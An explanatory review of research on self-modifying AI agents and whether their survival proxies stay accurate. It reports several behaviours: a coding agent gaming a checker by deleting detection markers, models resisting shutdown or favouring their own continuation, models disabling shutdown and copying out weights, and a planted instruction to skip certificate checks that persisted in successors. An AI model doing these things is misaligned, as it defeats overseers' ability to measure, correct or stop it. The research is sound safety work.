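Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that are slightly imperfect in one of four ways. An agent may choose actions that are up to ε worse than the best available, counting all their later effects. Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step, its probabilities may be wrong by up to ε, or it may discount the future too heavily. They measure the value lost from step t onwards, as seen from step t. The examples below use ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the most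 an agent can gain or lose is 10. In the last row the correct factor is 0.99, which raises the maximum to 100.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly bad choices | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.24 at step 31, 10 from step 67 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Slightly wrong probabilities | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
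| Too much discounting | A longer formula in both discount factors | About 87 out of 100 at every step |

Losses grow only when the agent makes bad choices. A loss of δ at step t is worth γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent's first choice is at most ε worse than the best, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). This limit rises with t because discounting gives later losses less weight, so a distant loss can be very large when it occurs.

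Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose each step in the robot's case is a day, and the robot installs a program that looks after it perfectly for 66 days and neglects it completely from day 67. Discounted to the first day, the loss from this neglect is 0.9^66 × 10, or a little under 0.01, so the robot counts as making only a tiny mistake. But on day 67 it loses everything. If it had kept its original program and the same margin of error, it would have chosen again on day 67, and its error then would also have been at most 0.01.

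Agents with slightly wrong knowledge don't deteriorate like this because they still always choose the option they rate highest. A robot that misjudges the chance of a fault by 1% has no reason to install a successor that it expects to do worse. The loss can still be large, as the last row shows. An agent that discounts the future too heavily may accept a bad future in exchange for a few good days now, and it will keep making such choices.

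These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. An agent that really cares less about the future also loses little by its own standard. The danger is greatest when designers add discounting only to make calculation easier. The first bound, however, is an average, so with these numbers an agent could install a successor that behaves as badly as possible after an observation with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and still count as nearly perfect. The analysis also assumes, as Theorem 16 does, that utility doesn't depend on self-modification.

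### Why a smarter successor is hard to predict

Better arithmetic won't let a robot predict exactly what aוה better planner it wants to install would do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that if you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue. One reader asked whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but they would then be running the program by hand, and a robot that had to do this for every situation its successor might meet would never finish.

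Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to the agent being smaller than the world that contains it. It can't store a complete model of that world or work out everything that follows from its own beliefs, so it has to trust its later self, as a driver plans a route to a new city without planning every step. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining intelligences greater than our own.

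The robot can still know something about such a successor. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, and *Vingean reflection*, an online reference entry, says that this justified their belief that it was trying to win. Similarly, the robot might prove that its successor will check, before every action, that the action keeps it in working order.

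Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proofs of this kind. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff circulated as a draft in 2013, models agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose the robot and its successor both take only actions they can prove safe, using the same rules of proof. The robot can't examine each of its successor's future proofs, so it needs to prove in general that any action that is provably safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. If P is "draining the battery is safe", a robot that could prove the general claim could also prove P, and it could prove every other action safe in the same way.

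The robot can give such a guarantee for a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation has to reason less powerfully than the one before. Trusting successors without a guarantee can lead to the procrastination paradox, in which each day's robot leaves the recharging to the next day's robot, confident that it will get done, and no robot ever does it. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the known results avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

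### Results from 2025 and 2026

Demski and colleagues extended the work on tiling to agents that maximise expected utility, relying on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at the start. Instead of rewiring itself, the agent could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired agent would have acted, with the same results. Self-modification therefore never gives it an advantage if utility depends only on outward behaviour. The agent doesn't have to trust anyone, because it has already made every decision.

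A further theorem covers an agent that makes each decision when the time comes. The agent knows that its later choices will maximise expected utility but not what they will be, and it still has no reason to modify itself. The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that a modification can change the response to only one observation, and that the agent either values its future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice was or overestimates its value. The paper compares valuing a choice this accurately to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. It also notes that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

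These theorems explain why an agent might trust a later self that decides in the same way. The robot has the harder problem of deciding whether to accept a program that reasons better than its own. It also values its own body, so its utility depends on more than outward behaviour.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, takes a more practical approach, with working software. A program may propose any change to its own rules, but a small trusted checker admits the change only with a proof that it extends the old rules without altering their existing results. One change made a number at the start of an expression mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepted it because existing expressions keep their results; (+ 1 2), for example, still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no one could prove that such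 a change preserves existing results.

The robot couldn't lower its alarm level from 11 volts to 9 under this rule, because the old program sounds the alarm at 10 volts and the new one wouldn't. It could add a rule for fuel cells if the old program didn't cover them. The proof would guarantee that nothing had changed for batteries, but not that the rule for fuel cells was good. That depends on what survival means for a machine with a fuel cell, which the checker can't determine.

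An agent that lacks proofs might judge successors from its record of past changes. But according to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), general guarantees that learning will work hold under self-modification only if there is a single fixed limit on the complexity of every model the agent could give itself. A robot that can adopt ever more flexible models may find one that fits every past repair but mispredicts the next one.

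Some experimental evidence suggests that good results at the time of a change are a poor guide to later behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted test tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The experiment shows that such a fault can persist after the tests that caused it have been replaced, but not how often such faults arise without a deliberate attack.

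A theorem would settle the question of foresight if it showed that an agent with limited computing power, learning as it goes, can keep its total losses from growing over a long series of modifications. The theorem couldn't assume that the agent already knows how good its successor's choices will be, and it would have to let utility depend on the agent's own body. A proof that no such agent is possible would also settle the question. It would mean that an agent could try to protect its standard of survival and still lose it through a series of small mistakes.

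## Whether evolution's answer carries over to artificial agents

Tailcalled's explanation was only about evolved creatures. Whether it also applies to a robot depends on three claims that the phrase "out of distribution" combines: that the agent never encountered self-modification while it was being shaped, that it can't make up for this by reasoning, and that no later selection repairs the proxies. All three are true of an animal with a rewired tongue. The claim about reasoning already fails for people, since transplant patients can work out that rejection is a false alarm.

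### Whether self-modification was absent while the agent was shaped

A designer can make self-modification part of an agent's history from the beginning. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a workable version until capable language models arrived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

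Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools and working methods. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at a programming test, then proposes and writes an improvement to its program, which produces a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and less likely to pick those with many offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

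After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and picking the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. This suggests the modified agents had also become better at making further modifications.

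Self-modification was therefore in distribution for this lineage. Every agent after the first existed because its parent had changed its own program, and a change that destroyed the ability to edit code ended that branch. But the language model never changed, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The agents also didn't have to judge whether they were surviving. An agent in the archive stayed there however badly it scored, so its score, a proxy for performance, affected only how many offspring it was likely to have.

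A further run shows what can happen when agents can edit how they are measured. When its record of past work grew long, the language model sometimes made up a command and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. To detect made-up tool use, they had the agent's program add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers into its own text, where a hidden checker would find them. The highest possible score was 2.

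In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It still produced imaginary results, but it had stopped writing the markers the checker used to detect them, although its instructions said not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and report that it happened more often when the agents could see the checker's code.

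This resembles the robot cutting the wire to its alarm bell, except that this alarm concerned the quality of the agent's work. It isn't clear that the agent was trying to fool anyone, because the edit replaced the markers with a tidier format, and an edit made purely for tidiness would have earned the same score.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to survival, at least in name. Its agents were small language models that explored simulated computer networks and tried to free storage space. Space stood in for survival because an agent with more of it could keep more backup copies of itself. After every 4,500 records, the experimenters trained a new version on the attempts that had freed space. They ran three lineages for thirteen versions each. One learned from all its past data, another from its three latest rounds, and the third from the three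 rounds with the best results.

The lineage that used all its data went from freeing 2.5% of the available space to freeing 16.9%. The one that used recent data went from 3.4% to 12.0%. The lineage that used its best rounds rose from 4.5% to 13.9% by its eleventh version, but fell back to 4.5% by the thirteenth.

Dodgson and colleagues argue that their arrangement does away with proxies because storage keeps the agent in existence. In the experiment, however, the agent's existence did not depend on storage. The instructions told the agent to free space for future backups, but the experimenters produced each new version on schedule, even in the lineage that collapsed. If an agent made a network unusable, the software generated a new one. A robot that demolished its charging station to make room for spare batteries would get no such replacement. Freed space was a proxy for performance, and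 it would have been a bad proxy for survival whenever freeing it wrecked the system. By Koch's test, the experimenters' training procedure also did much of the modifying, and the agent only supplied the data.

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an older experiment in which simulated lives did depend on the outcome. Organisms lived only until they met a defined condition for death, such as letting the ball past the paddle in a version of the video game Pong. In some of these games, organisms stayed alive by exploiting flaws in the game's design. But the danger came from the game, not from anything the organisms had done to their own bodies or sensors.

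Other recent work studies agents that keep adapting after release. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and working methods. Safety training weakened as agents accumulated memories, and some agents built and reused tools with security holes. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that agents at first followed their training but drifted from it when breaking the rules brought higher rewards. Both studies are about safety and reward, so they show that self-modifying agents drift, but not that such agents lose track of their own survival.

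Self-modification is thus already part of some artificial agents' past, and designers could make it part of many more. But practice may prepare an agent only for the kinds of change it has practised, much as generations of salt shortage prepared rats for salt shortage. An agent whose ancestors rewrote their editing tools many times has had no practice at replacing a sensor. To find out how far practice carries over, someone could train two groups of simulated robots, one with fixed bodies and one that often changes its batteries and gauges, and make breakdown permanent in both. The experimenter would then offer both groups a type of power supply that neither had encountered. If only the practised robots recalibrated their alarms, lack of practice would explain the others' failure.

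### Whether an agent can reason its way past the gap

Unlike the animal with the rewired tongue, a robot facing its first battery change can read the manual and lower its alarm level in advance.

Most of the relevant tests use language models, which have no battery gauge. The nearest equivalent is a sentence in their instructions saying that someone is about to shut them down or replace them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive of how models respond. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate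 fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown completely when told how to allow it, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Explaining that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped also ended the resistance completely. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more on hearing that. The models had more likely taken the maths problems as their task and the shutdown as an obstacle to it.

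Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of resistance. Each of their 1,000 scenarios compares a system in use with a proposed replacement that scores up to five percentage points better on average. A model judges every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. It counts as biased if it recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system but recommends switching when it plays the replacement. Among 23 models, the share of scenarios showing this bias ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4 that does not reason at length before answering.

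Reasoning reduced the bias. Qwen3-30B was biased in 76.6% of scenarios without extended reasoning and 33.2% with it. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. Part of the reduction may occur because reasoning models detect that they are in a test. When the instructions included an explicit statement that it was a test, the rate fell to 19.7% for the reasoning version of Qwen but hardly changed for the version without reasoning.

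The experimenters also varied the relation between the two systems. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model after further training, lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% without reasoning and from 33.2% to 16.7% with it. The second drop isn't strong evidence, because the reasoning model's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. With real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. This could reflect a sense of shared identity or only a brand preference learned in training.

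The results also call for caution because the "self" in most of these scenarios is a role that the instructions assigned a moment earlier, and a model may just be arguing for whichever system it was assigned. This can't fully explain the results, because the models' verdicts as the replacement mostly matched those they gave as neutral judges, and the distortion came mainly from the role of the system facing removal. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to make way for nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

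#### Changing what counts as surviving

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested the definition of survival directly. They took five language models and made five versions of each. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was a single running instance, and the others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model was and when it would end, and removed anything that expressed a preference or said what the model ought to do.

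They then gave the models choices about deletion, replacement and copying, and sampled up to 64 answers for each version in each scenario. The table shows averages over the five models. The first column of figures shows the percentage-point change from the untrained models, and the rest show percentages of answers.

| What the model learned that it is | Refuses to let that thing end | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Approves a copy of itself |
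|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Its weights | +45 | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Its model family | +27 | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Its goal | +8 | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| One running instance | +52 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The models mostly defended what they had learned to identify with and were often more willing than before to give up other things. Those that identified with their weights refused to let a maintainer delete every copy of those weights, but usually accepted shutdown if the weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with one instance refused in both cases, since the instance would end either way.

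This result is encouraging for an agent facing an unfamiliar change. Each model used a general statement of what it was to infer what it would lose in a particular event, although no training example had shown it what to choose. The inference was sometimes easy, because the training had already included the statement that anything with the same weights *is* the model. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and lightly, and the models picked from a list of options without acting on any of them. The models were also given an accurate description of each event, whereas a robot with a misleading gauge first has to discover that the gauge is misleading.

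Developers can train an agent to care about survival as well as teach it a definition of survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that argued for the model's continued operation, citing the unfinished work and accumulated context that a shutdown would destroy. The trained models made similar arguments in longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and migration to other machines. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued openly for its continued operation but did not refuse or deceive.

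#### When the changes outrun the reasoning

Better reasoning may not be enough if the same abilities let an agent change itself more. In an online debate about what evolution implies for AI, one participant argued that a more powerful AI could reshape itself and invent new technology, giving it more ways to reach situations where its goals differ from what its training rewarded. Another replied that our species had still multiplied after human brains made it far more powerful, so evolution's proxies had worked well where it mattered.

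The first participant pointed out that the record so far fits several accounts of what evolution was selecting for equally well. It might have been selecting for copies of genes as physical molecules, or for the same information in any medium. If everyone moved their minds into computers, the result could count as a complete failure under the first description and a success under the second. Humans also provide little relevant evidence, since they have so far changed their own bodies and brains very little.

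An agent's greater power to change itself can cancel out the benefit of its greater foresight. Suppose each change that a robot makes has a 2% chance of breaking the link between its gauge and its condition without the robot noticing. After 50 changes, the link has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of being intact. A cleverer robot that catches nine out of ten of these faults in advance lowers the risk to 0.2% per change and raises that chance to about 90%. But if its abilities also let it make 500 changes, the chance falls back to about 37%. The argument from power is therefore right if agents find new ways to change themselves faster than they get better at checking the results, but no experiment has compared the two rates.

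The claim that artificial agents can't reason about changes they weren't prepared for is too strong. Language models can apply a stated standard to a change described to them. An experiment could test whether they can also keep a machine running after a change that makes its instruments misleading. Each of several language models would run a small isolated computer that stops for good when its power runs out, and would be offered a better power supply with a gauge on a different scale. Half of the models would get the manual. The number of computers still running a month later would show how well the models adjusted to the new gauge, and comparing the two halves would show whether they could do so without the manual.

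### Whether selection repairs the proxies afterwards

If neither practice nor reasoning prepares an agent for a change, selection might still correct the damage in later generations. Robots that install the new battery but keep the old alarm level have a 0.60 chance of lasting a year, compared with 0.95 for those that reset it. Suppose one robot in a hundred starts with the right level, and the workshop replaces its losses with copies of the survivors. After ten years about half the robots will have the right level, and after twenty about 99% will, even if nobody works out why it is better.

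Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise his case in *The Selfish Machine* before criticising it. Selection needs individuals that differ, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that inherit them. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, because many versions exist and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He also thinks competition will push companies and governments to give the most effective systems more autonomy. Since selection usually produces creatures that look after themselves, he expects advanced AI systems to become selfish and eager for power.

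Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have produced many gentle and obedient ones by preventing aggressive dogs from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, they can select for whatever traits they like. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and note that it doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed for lethality. They share Hendrycks's fears about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

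They don't think market competition amounts to going feral. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators care about crashes. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders also worked without knowing about DNA. When they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, that was a good reason to be careful, but it didn't mean that selection had become blind.

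An AI system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their reply holds if selection is the only source of selfishness, but there could be another. Hao and Ho's models became more protective of themselves, and more willing to approve copies, after training that only described what they were. Selection could then act on a tendency that nobody had selected for or intended.

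Both sides of the dispute should agree that selection improves whatever decides which designs get copied, and for the robot's alarm this matters more than the dispute itself. Accurate alarms will spread if the workshop copies the robots that last longest, but alarms fixed at "alive" will spread if it copies the ones that report the best health. The coding agent that removed the markers is an example of the second case. Its false score of 2 was the highest in the run, and the rule for choosing parents would have made it more likely to be chosen than the agent with a genuine score of 1.67.

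#### Selection inside a single system

Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI in charge of its own improvement would plan the changes, so its evolution wouldn't be blind either. A forum essay on AI that can maintain itself without people argues that blind selection would continue anyway, inside the system. Hardware wears out and has to be replaced, and each part holds code that may differ slightly from the code elsewhere. Any variant that gets more copies of itself into the replacement parts will become more common. The essay argues that no controller could catch all such variants, because the system's effects on the world are too complex to predict and the controller would need another controller to correct it.

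Readers objected that computers already copy software almost perfectly, and that a system could store spare copies of its goals and compare them. The essay's author replied that this fixes a flipped bit but not newly learned code, which has no correct original. This is reasonable, but it shows only that harmful variants can appear. A variant that starts in one part in a million and gains 1% on its rivals with each round of replacements would take nearly 1,400 rounds to reach half of the parts. If inspections removed 2% of its copies each round, it would die out. The author didn't estimate the real rates, so the argument doesn't show that harmful variants would spread.

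#### Individuals and patterns

The variants in the essay need the system to last only as a place where they can be copied. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and a long life helps only if it leads to more of them. Suppose robots of one design in the workshop each have a 0.95 chance of surviving each year, but nobody builds any more of them. Robots of another design have only a 0.80 chance, but they are cheap, and each year the workshop adds one new robot of that design for every two it had at the start of the year. If the workshop starts with a thousand of each, after ten years it will have about 600 of the durable robots and nearly 13,800 of the cheap ones.

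Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction for genes. The genes of cocker spaniels have spread because people like floppy ears, but this doesn't make the spaniels selfish. Boudry and Friederich think the idea of selfish genes explains little when a breeder does the selecting.

Existing self-improving systems mostly select patterns in this sense. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better editing tool spread through the many descendants of the agent that introduced it, while each agent kept its own place in the archive regardless. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search measures how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. A mediocre agent could still be valuable to such a system for its offspring.

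The storage experiment may contain a pattern that spread only because it was easy to copy. In the lineage that used all its data, the share of code that eventually ran rose from 21% to 85%, but the share that worked on the first try fell from 11% to zero. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail on purpose because error messages are informative. But the training data included every step of a successful attempt, even failed first tries. A clean attempt produced three records, and one with an error produced at least four. Writing faulty code and then fixing it may have spread because it left more records.

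Hao and Ho found something similar when models could choose the training data for a successor. In 67% to 88% of answers, the models devoted half of the data to teaching their own idea of what a self is. Those that identified with a single running instance did so 69% of the time, even though by their own definition no successor could be that instance, so the idea would have spread without the self surviving. Hao and Ho argue that models generally want a successor to *be* them and not just to share their beliefs, because few chose to train it to identify with something else. But the untrained models made much the same choices in that test, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the training. Models may also act for the benefit of other systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that they disabled shutdown processes and copied out weights to protect themselves or another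 model.

Selection acts on artificial agents after they change, and it can work much faster than it does on animals. It will repair a survival proxy only if agents that misjudge their own condition leave fewer copies, which was mostly not the case in the systems described here. One test would be to run three populations of self-modifying agents on machines that stop permanently when their power runs out. The experimenter would replace the losses in the first population with copies of the agents still running, in the second with copies of those whose gauges gave the best readings, and in the third with whichever designs the agents themselves had copied most. After enough generations, the gauges in the first population should be useful, while those in the second should overstate the agents' condition. The third would show whether agents that spread well also keep themselves in working order.
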